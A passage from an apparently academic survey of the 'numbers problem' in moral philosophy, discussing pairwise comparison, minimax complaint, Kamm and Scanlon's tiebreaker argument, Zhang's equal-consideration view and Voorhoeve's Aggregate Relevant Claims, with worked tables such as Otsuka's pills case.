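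A case from Otsuka shows how. A disease has left four people unable to move their arms or legs, and we have three pills. Ada, Ben and Cal would each regain the use of both arms by taking one pill, and further pills wouldn't help them. Dora would regain one limb for each pill she took. If we put every pill to good use, we have four options, and the table gives the number of limbs each person would regain:

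| Option | Ada | Ben | Cal | Dora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i: no pills for Dora | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| ii: one pill for Dora | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| iii: two pills for Dora | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| iv: all three pills for Dora | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Otsuka assumes that regaining two limbs is about twice as good for a person as regaining one, and regaining three about three times as good.

### Pairwise comparison

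Nagel proposed pairwise comparison as a way of taking each person's point of view seriously. We can apply it to two options as follows:

1. Pick one person who would do better under the first option and one who would do better under the second.
2. Ask which of them has the stronger claim.
3. Repeat this for every such pair of people, and choose the option that favours the person with the strongest claim.

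Adding people with weaker claims makes no difference. Nagel describes a family deciding whether to move to the city so that a disabled child can get treatment. He thought the treatment would be just as urgent if the family had two healthy children instead of one.

For Nagel, a person's claim can be strong because they are very badly off or because they have a lot to gain. Chapman points out in *Counting the Numbers Fairly* that it is unclear how to combine these two factors. In the pills case, however, we can start with what each person would gain.

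If we choose between i and ii, only Cal and Dora are affected. Cal would gain two limbs from the pill and Dora only one, so we should choose i. Similarly, we should choose ii over iii because Ben would gain more than Dora, and iii over iv because Ada would gain more than Dora. In these last two comparisons, Dora would also be better off without the extra pill than Ben or Ada would be without their only one. But if we choose between iv and i, Dora would gain three limbs from iv, while Ada, Ben and Cal would each gain only two from i. Since we can't add Ada, Ben and Cal's gains together, we should choose iv.

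So i beats ii, ii beats iii, iii beats iv, and iv beats i. Whatever we do, pairwise comparison implies that we should have done something else. Otsuka concludes that we can't consistently refuse to combine people's claims while also holding that a larger benefit to one person comes before a smaller benefit to another. Taurek can avoid this inconsistency by denying that larger benefits come first, but most contractualists can't.

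Someone who adds up benefits can avoid the cycle by choosing i over iv, because i rescues three people from complete paralysis. Otsuka admits that people with ordinary views about adding face a different cycle, which involves 26 buttons labelled a to z. Button a spares one person an afternoon of excruciating pain, and each later button spares twice as many people a slightly milder pain, until z spares about 34 million people the mildest pain. Most of us would prefer each button over the one before it, but would also prefer a over z. Otsuka suggests that we may be making a mistake about small differences, which we could correct without giving up much. The pills case is harder to explain as a mistake of this kind, because it has only four options and the use of a whole limb is at stake at every step.

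The result of a pairwise comparison can also depend on how we take up other people's points of view. *On the Moral Importance of Numbers* contrasts Nagel's idea of taking them all up at once with a version that takes them up one at a time. Suppose a claim to be saved from death has a strength of 10 and a claim to be saved from paralysis has a strength of 7, but each person may treat their own claim as 1.5 times as strong. If we take up one viewpoint at a time, the person facing paralysis can rank their own claim first, by 10.5 to 10, and the two people disagree. If we take up both at once, the death claim outweighs the paralysis claim by 15 to 10.5, and both people can agree that we should save the person who is dying.

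### The greater-burden principle

Under the greater-burden principle, we reject an option if it would burden someone more than the alternative would burden anyone. To compare two options, we find the most that any one person would lose under each relative to the other, and reject the option with the larger loss. If the two losses are equal, we reject neither.

Choosing by the strongest individual complaint gives the same results as pairwise comparison when claims depend only on what people stand to lose. But a cycle has a worse effect here, because we use this method to decide which options to reject. We have to reject i because of iv, ii because of i, iii because of ii, and iv because of iii. All four ways of using the pills would then be wrong, and throwing the pills away would obviously be wrong too.

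We can avoid this by measuring each person's loss against the best they could get under any of the options. Voorhoeve's *Should Losses Count?* discusses a view of this kind, the Complaint Model, on which someone can reject an option if their complaint against it is larger than anyone else's complaint against any alternative. Dora would lose three limbs under i, and nobody would lose more than two under any other option, so she can reject i. Nobody can reject ii, iii or iv, because the largest complaint against each is the same. The principle now permits these three options, but it doesn't tell us which to choose.

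### Minimax complaint

The minimax complaint rule ranks the options by the same complaints:

1. For each person, find the most they could get under any option.
2. For each option, work out how far each person falls short of that amount.
3. Choose the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

Ada, Ben and Cal could each get two limbs at most, and Dora could get three, so the complaints are as follows:

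| Option | Ada | Ben | Cal | Dora | Largest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| ii | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| iii | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| iv | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Options ii, iii and iv tie. We could try to break the tie by comparing the second-largest complaints, but these are also 2 in each case. The third-largest are 0, 1 and 2 respectively, so we should choose ii. If we minimised the total complaint instead, we would choose i. This option also restores the most limbs, because the most each person could get is fixed, so minimising the sum of people's shortfalls also maximises the sum of their benefits.

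A numbers sceptic should be suspicious of this way of breaking ties. When we can save either one person or five, the largest complaint against each option is a death. If we save the one, the second-largest complaint is also a death, but if we save the five, there is no second complaint. So the tiebreak favours the five. A contractualist who uses it needs to explain why other people's complaints should matter once the largest ones are equal. If they can't, they are left with a three-way tie in the pills case.

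### Looking at how well off people end up

Minimax complaint differs from maximin, the rule of making the worst-off person as well off as possible, because maximin depends on how well off people end up, not on what they could have had instead. Under every option in the pills case, at least one person regains no limbs, so maximin ranks all four equally. A refinement called leximin breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. It ranks i first, then ii, iii and iv. Leximin can't produce a cycle, because the levels it compares stay the same whatever the alternatives are.

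Scanlon wanted to take people's gains and losses into account because leximin can demand a large sacrifice for a small benefit. In Voorhoeve's example, a council can improve a park for Bob or remove a wall that blocks Ann's view of the sea:

| | Improve the park | Remove the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's well-being | 49 | 79 |
| Bob's well-being | 52 | 48 |

Leximin favours the park, because the worst-off person would then be at 49 instead of 48. But Ann can complain that she would lose 30 units so that Bob could gain four. Voorhoeve measures complaints by differences in the square root of well-being, which gives people who are worse off some priority, but not absolute priority. Ann's complaint against the park is then about 1.9 and Bob's complaint against removing the wall is about 0.3, so minimax complaint favours removing the wall. If Bob would instead be at 4 with the park and at 0 without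 it, his complaint would be 2, and minimax complaint would favour the park.

Choosing by the largest complaint can also make the choice depend on who is in which position. Chapman compares two outcomes for Tom, Dick and Harriet, A (1, 2, 3) and B (3, 1, 2). They contain the same levels of well-being, so leximin treats them as equally good. But Tom would lose two units under A, and nobody would lose more than one under B, so we should choose B by this rule. Rotating the numbers once more gives C (2, 3, 1). C beats B because Dick would lose two units under B, and A beats C because Harriet would lose two under C. The ranking is therefore cyclic, even though the three outcomes differ only in who gets which level of well-being.

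Chapman also shows what happens if we look only at gains and losses but refuse to let it matter who gets them. Suppose F gives the three people (1, 3, 3) and G gives them (4, 1, 1). Tom has the largest complaint, so pairwise comparison favours G. But we can argue for F as follows:

1. (1, 1, 3) is better than (1, 1, 2), by the Pareto principle.
2. So (1, 3, 1) is better than (1, 1, 2), since it only swaps what Dick and Harriet get in the better outcome.
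3. So F, (1, 3, 3), is better than (1, 1, 4), since we have only given Harriet two more units in both outcomes, and everyone's gains and losses are the same as before.
4. So F is better than G, since G only swaps what Tom and Harriet get in (1, 1, 4).

We can use the same method whenever one outcome has a higher total than another, so if we accept transitivity and every step, we end up as utilitarians. Contractualists can reasonably object to the swaps because they think we owe *Tom* a justification, and he has three units at stake between F and G but nothing at stake between F and (1, 1, 4).

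Voorhoeve argues that this concern for particular people can lead us badly astray. Nine hundred islanders live at equal distances around the coast of an island. They have a disease that gets steadily worse and kills after 1,000 days, and treatment stops it from getting any worse. We can take the treatment to the coast by one of two roads, and then have to drive round the island in one direction, treating one person a day:

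- By the Alpha road, we reach the first islander on day 1 and the last on day 900.
- By the Omega road, we reach the last islander on day 2, the first on day 3, and the other islanders in order until day 901.

The last islander would wait 898 days longer if we took Alpha, and everyone else would wait only two days longer if we took Omega. Under the minimax complaint rule, we should therefore take Omega. But every place in the queue would then come a day later, and someone would end up sicker than the last islander would under Alpha. Voorhoeve thinks we should obviously take Alpha.

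A contractualist can reply that we owe justifications to people, not to places in a queue. When Voorhoeve changes the case so that the waits are the same by either road, people disagree about whether we should spare the last islander the much larger loss. In the original case, though, people lose out too. If we take Omega, 899 people wait a total of 1,798 extra days so that one person can wait 898 fewer. It is hard to see how we could justify this without already assuming that their losses don't add up.

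### How the list of options affects the choice

Suppose we discover that Dora can't take more than two pills, so option iv is no longer available. We had decided on ii, so this shouldn't seem to matter. But the most that Dora can now get is two limbs, and her complaints are smaller:

| Option | Ada | Ben | Cal | Dora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| ii | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| iii | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

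The largest complaint is 2 in each case, and the second-largest are 0, 1 and 2, so we should now choose i, which was the worst option when iv was available. This violates contraction consistency, since ii is still available but we no longer choose it.

Voorhoeve doesn't think the violation is irrational in itself. We can distinguish the options, as in Tomlin's example of the candidates. If losses matter morally, choosing i when Dora could have had three limbs isn't the same as choosing i when she could have had only two. Voorhoeve gives the same answer to the economist Bertil Tungodden, who objected that complaints lead to intransitive choices.

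This shows that the rule is coherent, but we also have to be able to justify it to Cal. He regains the use of both arms when iv is unavailable and nothing when it is available, although we don't give Dora all three pills in either case. We would have to tell Cal that he must stay paralysed because of something we could have done for Dora but chose not to. We can't avoid this by ignoring the options we won't choose when we measure complaints, because we can't know which options those are until we have measured the complaints.

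Chapman notes that choosing by complaints has the same structure as minimax regret, a rule for individual decisions under uncertainty. Someone following that rule considers how much they might regret each choice, depending on how things turn out, and picks the one whose greatest possible regret is smallest. If we replace the ways things might turn out with different people, regrets become complaints. Decision theorists have long known that minimax regret can lead to intransitive choices. But a person who makes such choices for themselves bears the consequences, whereas here the consequences fall on Cal, who stays paralysed.

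### Attempts to avoid the cycle

Kamm (2005), in *Aggregation and two moral methods*, answers Otsuka's argument with an idea called virtual divisibility. In Otsuka's case, Dora needs all three pills, and each pill would restore two limbs to somebody else but only one to her. If we compare what each pill would do, we have no reason to choose iv over i. We might think it better for one person to regain three limbs than for three people to regain two each because we imagine that each of them needs one pill, and that a pill works better in the one person's body.

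This is a sensible way to decide where a pill does the most good, but it doesn't answer Dora's complaint. She would lose three limbs if we chose i, however many pills it would take to restore them.

Kamm also suggests that numbers sceptics shouldn't compare the sizes of benefits at all. When we say that three limbs for Dora outweigh two for Ada, we seem to balance two of Dora's limbs against Ada's two and treat the third as extra. Sceptics deny that we can substitute one person's benefit for another's in this way. If they give up such comparisons, they avoid the cycle, but they can no longer explain why we should save one stranger's life rather than another stranger's arm.

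Cohen's *Don't Count on Taurek* discusses a reply by Kirsten Meyer that makes a more limited change. On Meyer's view, if people are equally badly off and all need serious help, one person doesn't have a stronger claim just because we could do more for them. None of the four patients then has a stronger claim than the others, and we should use a procedure that gives each of them a chance.

Cohen objects that if two people are about to suffer terribly and one would suffer much more than the other, we should clearly save the one who would suffer more. This is enough to bring back the cycle. Suppose we have three pills and four people who will each suffer pain of 10 without treatment. One pill would reduce the pain of any of the first three people to 1, while one, two or three pills would reduce the fourth person's pain to 5, 1 or 0. Giving a pill to one of the first three reduces that person's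 pain by 9, always more than one extra pill would do for the fourth person. But giving the fourth person all three pills reduces their pain by 10, more than we could do for any of the others.

Cohen thinks that people who let numbers affect the odds of a lottery can avoid the cycle by denying that the fourth person's larger benefit decides the case against three others, and giving everyone a chance. People who think that numbers don't count at all can't give this reply. Cohen also mentions Tim Willenken's argument that common-sense morality produces cycles too. If it does, cycles are hardly a special problem for the sceptic.

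Hsieh, Strudler and Wasserman don't think that Kamm's replies work, but they also don't think that pairwise comparison leads to a cycle when we apply it properly. Its purpose is to find a decision that we can justify from each person's point of view, and for this we need to consider all the options together. On their account, the person who is worst off under an option has a complaint if another option would make them better off without making anyone else become as badly off as they are now. The results are:

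- Under i, Dora has no complaint, because helping her would leave somebody else with no working limbs.
- Under ii, Cal has no complaint, because helping him would leave Dora with none.
- Under iii, Ben has a complaint, because we could have chosen ii, which would still have left Dora with one.
- Under iv, Ada has a complaint, because we could have chosen iii, which would still have left Dora with two.

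So we may choose either i or ii. They add that Dora might have a much weaker complaint against i, because she could have gained more than anyone else. If we count this complaint, ii comes first, i second, and iii and iv tie for last.

This is the most convincing reply to Otsuka, since it explains why each person could accept the decision. But it avoids the cycle partly by changing what counts as a complaint. A complaint now depends mainly on whether someone else would become as badly off as the person complaining, and the size of the losses is secondary. By this definition, only Bob has a complaint in the case of Ann and Bob, because removing the wall would leave him at 48, while improving the park would leave Ann at 49. The council would therefore have to improve the park, the result that made leximin look too extreme.

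### When we can use each procedure

When there are only two options and claims depend on what people stand to lose, the three procedures never conflict. They all require us to free Jones from the transmitter. They also go against the common verdict on Life vs Paraplegias, and Zhang considers this a serious problem for any view that simply weighs one person's interest against another's.

With more than two options, we can use pairwise comparison if at least one option is never beaten. This is true in the pills case once option iv is removed, because i beats ii and ties with iii. If every option is beaten, we need a different procedure. The greater-burden principle can then rule out some options if we measure each person's burdens against the best that person could get, but it may leave several options that we can't choose between.

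The minimax complaint rule always leaves us with at least one option, but we have to consider the whole list at once. A hospital committee that considers all four options together will choose ii, but if it drops iv at its first meeting and applies the rule to the rest at its second, it will choose i. So the rule is best suited to cases like the lifeguard's, where the options are few and nobody can add to them.

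Scanlon's contractualism is about principles, and the list of possible principles is much harder to limit. Anyone can propose a principle that puts their own interests first. If we include such a principle for each person, and each could reach the same high level of well-being under their own, then everyone's complaint is measured from that level. The worst-off person will always have the largest complaint, so minimising the largest complaint will be the same as following maximin. To avoid this, contractualists need a reason to exclude some principles before comparing complaints.

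## The tiebreaker argument for saving more people

When we can save either one stranger or two others, comparing complaints one at a time ends in a tie, and contractualists seem to have no better reason than Taurek to save the two. Kamm devised the best-known argument for breaking the tie without adding up lives, and Scanlon adopted it in *What We Owe to Each Other*. Suppose we have some medicine. Alan needs all of it to survive, while Bob and Christine need only half each. The argument builds up to this case by adding one person at a time:

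1. If only Alan needs the medicine, we have to give it to him.
2. If Bob needs it too and we can't save both, their claims balance, so we may save either.
3. If we can save Christine along with Bob, Taurek's principle still lets us choose either side, just as it would if she weren't in danger.
4. Christine can object that her life then makes no difference to what we have to do, although Alan's and Bob's lives do.
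5. Her life matters as much as theirs, so she can reasonably reject the principle.
6. Her presence must therefore break the tie, and we have to save Bob and Christine.

Christine objects to how a principle treats her, rather than claiming that two deaths are worse than one. The individualist restriction allows this objection, just as it allows one from someone whom a rule keeps off the grass because of their race. Scanlon also thinks the result is fair to Alan, because his life has counted for as much as anyone's. If he weren't in danger, we would have to save the other two without further thought.

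Taurek could accept the first two steps. The dispute is over whether Christine makes no difference under his principle, and whether giving her life due weight requires saving her group.

### Whether Christine makes no difference

Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, denies step 4. On the version of Taurek's view he considers, we must save one group or the other, we may choose either, and we must save everyone in the group we choose. So Christine does change what we may do. We may now save her, and if we save Bob we must save her too. Alan and Bob make the same kind of difference, since we may save either of them and must save anyone we can save along with him. It matters that the difference is of the same kind, because a principle requiring us to choose between Alan and Bob and give Christine a cookie would also let her make a difference, but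 would obviously be unfair.

Kamm and Scanlon could reply that Christine should affect which side we choose, not just who gets medicine afterward. Doggett answers by adding a fourth person, Diane, whom we can save along with Bob and Christine. If we have a duty to save the larger group, we already had to choose their side before Diane appeared. If the four were stranded on two islands, her arrival would change who gets into the rescue boat, but not where the boat goes. So if Taurek's principle is unfair to Christine, the duty to save the larger group seems unfair to Diane.

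The two women's situations still differ, since Christine arrives when the sides are tied and Diane doesn't. The objection might be that someone who can't break even a tie has no real influence, but under Taurek's principle nobody can break a tie. Alan wouldn't have broken one either if he had been the one to join it. Christine may have reason to want a principle that lets people break ties, but she can't say that Taurek's principle lets others do so and not her. Doggett therefore seems right that the principle isn't unfair in the way that step 4 requires.

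### Whether the argument combines claims

Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, attacks the last step. Bob's and Christine's claims are each exactly as strong as Alan's, so comparing Alan with either of them gives a tie. We can break the tie only by considering Bob's and Christine's claims together, which Otsuka calls an "appeal to the claim of a group of individuals". If so, the argument adds up claims, which the individualist restriction was supposed to prevent.

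Suikkanen replies that Alan's and Bob's claims cancel each other out, which leaves only Christine's. We have to save her, and since we can then save Bob as well, we should. Bob is lucky to be in Christine's group, and it could just as easily have been Alan. Rahul Kumar had also defended the argument by treating Bob's rescue as a matter of luck. On this reading, the argument doesn't require adding one person's claim to another's.

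But Alan's claim is as strong as Christine's, and the reason he can't press it against her seems to be that we have already used it to cancel Bob's. This makes the procedure a way of counting. If we want to know whether there are more guests than chairs, we can seat the guests one by one and see whether anyone is left standing. Pairing off claims likewise shows which group is larger, and a numbers sceptic has no more reason to save the side with a claim left over than to save the side with the higher head count.

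Doggett raises another problem. When only Alan and Bob are in danger, their claims don't disappear, since we still have to save one of them. If those claims disappear when Christine arrives, her need for help has removed our reason to save Bob. It is hard to see how it could, especially as we can save Bob and Christine together. Kamm defended something like this reading in 1984 but moved away from it in later work.

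Hirose tried to avoid Otsuka's objection by falling back on Kamm's argument from transitivity, which compares each side with saving Bob alone. Brooks (2002) objects in *Saving the Greatest Number* that we can't use this comparison because saving Bob alone isn't one of our options. This objection seems too strict, but sceptics can still resist Kamm's argument by scoring each person's survival separately.

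Brooks agrees with Otsuka that the tiebreaker argument combines claims, but doesn't think this makes it consequentialist. If the rescuer might drown, for example, Kamm and Scanlon can count the rescuer's own claim and say there is no duty to save anyone, while most consequentialists would care only about how many people survive. *Who Is Afraid of Numbers?* (2008) argues more generally that Kamm and Scanlon have made their task harder than necessary, since one can allow aggregation and respect the separateness of persons without being a consequentialist. This may well be true, but it couldn't rescue the theory in Scanlon's 1998 book, which treated the individualist restriction as central to contractualism.

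### Helga's finger

If Bob's claim doesn't disappear, the obvious alternative is that our reasons to save Bob and Christine add up to a stronger reason than our reason to save Alan. (Doggett also considers whether balancing claims could be a procedure that rescuers have to go through, like tossing a coin. But doctors who simply treat the larger group haven't done anything wrong by skipping it, and if the procedure is only counting, we don't need to repeat it when we already know the numbers.)

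Doggett uses a new case to test the idea that reasons add up. Fred and George will both die without our medicine, and we can save only one of them. George needs slightly less than Fred, and if we save him, the leftover medicine would save Helga from losing a finger. Our reasons to save Fred and George are equally strong, so if our reason to help Helga adds to our reason to save George, we would have to save George. But Doggett thinks we may still save Fred, and Kamm and Scanlon would agree.

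Kamm says that taking away Fred's chance of living for such a small benefit would disrespect him, and that Helga has no complaint if we save him. Doggett replies that Helga can say everything that Christine said. If nobody else needed the medicine, we would have to use it to save Helga's finger. Somebody will die whatever we do, but we can still prevent the loss of a finger. And if we ignore Helga when choosing between Fred and George, her presence makes no difference to which of them we save.

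Kamm could instead accept that the reasons add up in both cases and say that what matters is their *rough* strength. Our reason to save George and Helga would then be only slightly stronger than our reason to save Fred, while our reason to save Bob and Christine would be much stronger than our reason to save Alan. But Taurek could say that our reason to save Alan is roughly as strong as our reasons to save any number of others. Doggett also suspects that we judge rough strength by first deciding whom we have to save. Most of us would think that we should save Helga and George if Helga stood to lose her legs, but we can't learn from this how large her loss has to be for that to be true, or why.

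The defence of coin tosses in *How to count sore throats* better explains why the cases differ. Fred would lose his chance of living for the sake of a finger, while Alan would lose his for the sake of Christine's equal chance. But on this explanation Alan and Christine have equally strong complaints, so the tiebreaker argument does not break the tie.

Doggett concludes that we may save either the larger or the smaller group. *Counting People and Making People Count* (2020) comes close to this view. It rejects Jay Wallace's newer attempt to reconcile contractualism with a duty to save the greater number, then uses two everyday cases to suggest that common sense doesn't support the duty as clearly as it seems to. If we may save either group, contractualists would have nothing to explain in Life vs Lives. But this view is much harder to believe when the larger group contains a million people.

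### Lotteries and larger groups

Even if Christine's presence has to make a difference, it doesn't follow that it has to decide which side is saved. Otsuka (2006), in *Saving lives, moral theory, and the claims of individuals*, and other critics point out that a weighted lottery also makes her presence count, because it improves her side's odds.

Scanlon replies that people who favour this lottery already accept that Christine's need is a reason to save her side. He adds that Alan's need has also received its full weight, so there is no reason to "reshuffle the moral deck" by drawing lots. In *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, Saunders (2009) argues that this reply fails. The reply certainly changes the argument, because Christine's original objection was that she made no difference, and under the lottery she does. Scanlon now needs to say that she makes the *wrong* difference,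 and as Doggett observes about a similar move against Taurek, this just restates the conclusion. There may be other reasons to reject weighted lotteries, such as Adams's argument that they are disrespectful, but these reasons don't show that Christine's presence should decide whom we save.

Suikkanen thinks the option of tossing a coin raises a different problem that defeats the tiebreaker argument. If we save Bob and Christine outright, Alan can complain that he was certain to die. If we toss a coin, everyone has a 50% chance of living, so nobody has a complaint as strong as his. Contractualists who aim to minimise the strongest complaint should therefore toss the coin.

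Suikkanen's solution is to ask which principle people would accept before they knew who would be in which boat. Saving the larger group would give each person a two-thirds chance of survival, compared with one half under the coin toss. In 1,000 such emergencies, with 3,000 people in danger, about 2,000 would live if the larger group were always saved and 1,500 if a coin were tossed. Suikkanen then matches the deaths under one principle against the deaths under the other, one by one. The coin toss leaves about 500 deaths unmatched, and nobody who would die under the other principle can counter these people's complaints.

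Comparing people's prospects in this way doesn't require us to add up their losses, but like Taurek's agreement among the islanders, it only works if they don't know where they will be. The matching is supposed to justify the principle even to Alan, who does know. But it pairs off deaths to see which principle results in more of them, just as the original argument paired off claims to see which boat had more people in it. So if pairing off claims in a single emergency is a way of counting, pairing off deaths across a thousand emergencies is too.

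Zhang objects that the tiebreaker argument also can't explain why people seem to have a stronger claim to rescue when they belong to a larger group. Suppose we could save either Alan or a billion people, including Bob and Christine. Each of the billion can complain that their life made no difference, but Christine could already say that when only Bob was with her. If anything, her complaint is now weaker, because the billion would outnumber Alan even without her.

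The tiebreaker argument is harder to apply to unequal harms. In Life vs Paraplegias, we have to assume that several people's claims to avoid paralysis can together tie with one person's claim to avoid death, so that one more person can break the tie. But then it seems that enough headaches could also tie with a death. Scanlon responded by requiring the smaller harm to be "relevant" to the larger one. Zhang points out that contractualists would have to explain why relevant harms may add up at all, and that if they could, they could apply the same explanation directly to Life vs Lives and wouldn't need the tiebreaker.

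Scanlon wrote in 2002 that he had been "under no illusion" that he had solved this problem, and that the pages on the tiebreaker argument had seemed to him the least satisfactory in the book. His more recent view no longer needs a tiebreaker, because the reasons of everyone on the other side can add up when someone considers rejecting a principle.

### Zhang's argument from equal consideration

Zhang defends a duty to save more people while keeping the individualist restriction, which Zhang applies only to the justification of rules. At the level of justification, we ask what reasons people have to accept or reject a rule. At the level of adjudication, we apply the rule to decide whom to help. Zhang thinks it confuses these levels to conclude that the restriction forbids a rule that tells us to count people. Similarly, each member of a club may have their own reasons to want decisions made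 by majority vote. Justifying that rule doesn't require adding up the members' reasons, even though applying it requires counting their votes.

Contractualists therefore need to find a reason that each person could have, on their own behalf, for wanting a rule that counts numbers. Zhang finds it in equal consideration. Suppose we would spend twice as much to save Alan's life as to save Bob's, although there is no relevant difference between them. Bob can complain that we value his life less than Alan's. Zhang applies the same idea to the lives we give up when we save someone:

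1. If we save Alan, we treat his life as important enough to justify giving up the value of saving two other people.
2. Bob's life is equally important, so we should think it important enough to justify giving up that much value too.
3. If we have a reason to save Bob even at the cost of two lives, we have a stronger reason to save him at the cost of only one.
4. Saving Bob would cost only one life, since we can save Christine along with him.
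5. So we have a stronger reason to save Bob than to save Alan, and if we save Alan, we undervalue Bob's life in comparison.

Christine can make the same complaint. On Zhang's view, then, saving the smaller group wrongs everyone in the larger one, which answers Anscombe's question of who is wronged. If the only reason to save Bob and Christine were that more people would survive, neither could complain that they in particular had been wronged.

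This argument also avoids some of the tiebreaker's problems. If the larger group had a million people, saving Alan would mean treating his life as worth giving up a million others, while refusing to give up one life for Bob. Bob would then have a much stronger complaint. A lottery wouldn't answer it, because his complaint isn't that he made no difference. Zhang says that once we know we have a stronger reason to save someone, we should act on it, just as we would save one person's life rather than draw lots between that life and another person's arm.

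Zhang says that when people have different amounts at stake, the value we are willing to give up for each person shouldn't be out of proportion to the strength of their interest. He doesn't give a formula, but a strict version would work as follows. Suppose avoiding death is worth 10 and avoiding paraplegia is worth 5. If we let *n* people become paraplegic to save one person's life, we give up 5*n* for an interest of 10. We should then be willing to give up half as much, or 2.5*n*, for an interest of 5. Helping the larger group would mean giving up 10, the value of the one person's life, so each of its members has a complaint if 2.5*n* is greater than 10, which is when *n* is greater than four. If we simply added up benefits, we would help the larger group when *n* was greater than two.

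In general, the number needed under this strict version is the square of the number needed under simple addition. If a death is ten million times as bad as a headache, it would take more than 100 trillion headaches to outweigh it, but some finite number would be enough. So equal consideration can't by itself explain why we should save the one person in Life vs Headaches. Zhang relies on a separate argument that a headache gives us no reason at all when someone's life is at stake.

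### Whether Zhang escapes Otsuka's objection

On Zhang's view, Bob and Christine each have a complete complaint, and neither has to complain on behalf of the pair. This improves on Scanlon's argument, which gave Christine a decisive claim only because Alan's had already been weighed against Bob's. But Bob's complaint still depends on Christine. If she weren't in danger, saving Alan would mean letting only one person die, and Bob could no longer say that we had undervalued him. His complaint relies on the premise that saving two people has more value than saving one other person.

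Zhang accepts this, and says that totals may play an indirect role by giving individuals personal reasons. His analogy is the Grand Canyon. Its impersonal value gives people who want to visit it a personal reason to object to turning it into a rubbish dump. But those visitors would lose a worthwhile experience, and we can understand that loss without comparing totals. By contrast, we can't tell whether Bob's life has been undervalued until we know whether two lives count for more than one.

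A numbers sceptic will deny that steps 3 and 4 give us a stronger reason to save Bob, because if we score each person's survival separately, saving Bob and Christine isn't more valuable than saving Alan. A rescuer who tosses a coin can also truthfully tell Bob that they would have been just as willing to save him if that meant letting two other people die.

Scanlon isn't a sceptic of this kind, since he accepts that some outcomes are impersonally worse than others. For contractualists like him, Zhang's argument avoids Otsuka's objection as Otsuka stated it, because it doesn't add one person's claim to another's. But step 3 already assumes that two deaths count more strongly against a rescue than one, which is what contractualists were trying to explain without adding people's losses together. Equal consideration can explain why saving Alan wrongs Bob and Christine if we already have a stronger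 reason to save them, but it doesn't give us that reason unless we add their losses together.

Parfit and others suggest that contractualists could use totals more directly, by saying that saving Alan wouldn't wrong anyone but would still be wrong because more people would die. Zhang rejects this because the duty to rescue people is part of what we owe to each other, and a theory of what we owe to each other should be able to explain it.

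## Views that add up only claims of comparable strength

Anyone who accepts the common verdicts on both Life vs Paraplegias and Life vs Headaches has to explain why we may add up cases of paralysis, but not headaches, against a death. The usual explanation is that a headache is too small to count when someone's life is at stake. Kamm made this a principle in 1993, calling it the Principle of Irrelevant Utilities. As Tomlin summarises it, some gains and losses are too small to enter into a decision when other people have much more at stake. One of Kamm's examples is a sore throat, which shouldn't decide which of two people lives.

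Scanlon made a similar suggestion in *What We Owe to Each Other*. If one harm is less serious than another but still "serious enough to be morally 'relevant' to it", we should take into account how many people would suffer each. If the lesser harm isn't relevant, we should prevent the more serious one, however many people would suffer the lesser. The suggestion fits the common verdicts but doesn't explain them. Zhang objects that Scanlon doesn't tell us what makes a harm relevant.

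According to *On the Moral Importance of Numbers*, Kamm rejected Scanlon's attempt to extend the tiebreaker argument to relevant harms, and in 2007 gave two other reasons for sometimes helping the larger group. She argued that helping people with weaker but still relevant claims doesn't disrespect the person with the strongest claim, and that the total loss from refusing to help them would be too great.

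Parfit criticised this kind of position, which he called the Close Enough View. *Is close enough good enough?* (Brown 2019) surveys several precise versions, all of which let us add up harms only when they are similar enough to the harm on the other side. Most philosophers who defend such views ask whom we should help. Larry Temkin instead asks which outcomes are better, so he must deny that "better than" is transitive to resist Norcross's chain from headaches to deaths.

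### Aggregate Relevant Claims

The most influential version is a principle that Voorhoeve proposed in 2014 and called Aggregate Relevant Claims. It has five clauses:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim on us to be helped, and nobody else does.
2. People's claims compete if we can't satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more its holder would gain from our help, and the worse off the holder would be without it.
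4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim it competes with.
5. We should choose an option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighting each by its strength.

Without the fourth clause, this would be ordinary aggregation with some priority for the worse off. To illustrate what the clause adds with invented numbers, suppose a claim to be saved from death has a strength of 100, from losing a leg 30, and from losing a finger 7. Suppose also that a claim is relevant if it is at least 20% as strong as the strongest competing claim.

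When someone's life is at stake, a claim needs a strength of at least 20 to count. A leg (30) meets this threshold, so we add up the legs. Three legs (90) don't outweigh a death, but four (120) do. A finger (7) falls below the threshold, so even a million fingers count for nothing. If we added up all the claims, 15 fingers (105) would outweigh a death.

Fingers do count when the stakes are lower. Against the loss of a leg, a claim needs a strength of only 6 to count, so five lost fingers, with a combined strength of 35, outweigh a lost leg. Mann (2026) defends and extends Voorhoeve's principle in a thesis, *The Relevance View*, and gives a similar pair of examples. A million broken fingers may outweigh one broken arm, but a million mild headaches can't outweigh a death.

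The 20% rule compares claims by the ratio of their strengths, which seems a better measure than the difference between them. Suppose claims were close enough if their strengths differed by no more than 75. Losing a leg would still be relevant to a death, and losing a finger still wouldn't. But a headache with a strength of 0.01 would be relevant to losing a leg, and 3,001 headaches would outweigh the leg. Hardly anyone who rejects adding up headaches against a death would accept this.

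Giving extra weight to people who are worse off can't replace the fourth clause, just as it couldn't explain why we should free Jones however many people are watching the match. Multiplying the strength of the claim against death by ten would only raise the number of fingers needed to outweigh it from 15 to 143.

Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list. It asked whether there was any number of paraplegias, and any number of day-long mild headaches, that we should prevent rather than save a young adult's life:

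| Enough paraplegias? | Enough headaches? | Views that agree | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Utilitarianism, moderate priority for the worse off | 4.1% |
| Yes | No | Aggregate Relevant Claims | 63.9% |
| No | No | Maximin, pairwise comparison | 31.2% |
| No | Yes | None of these | 0.8% |

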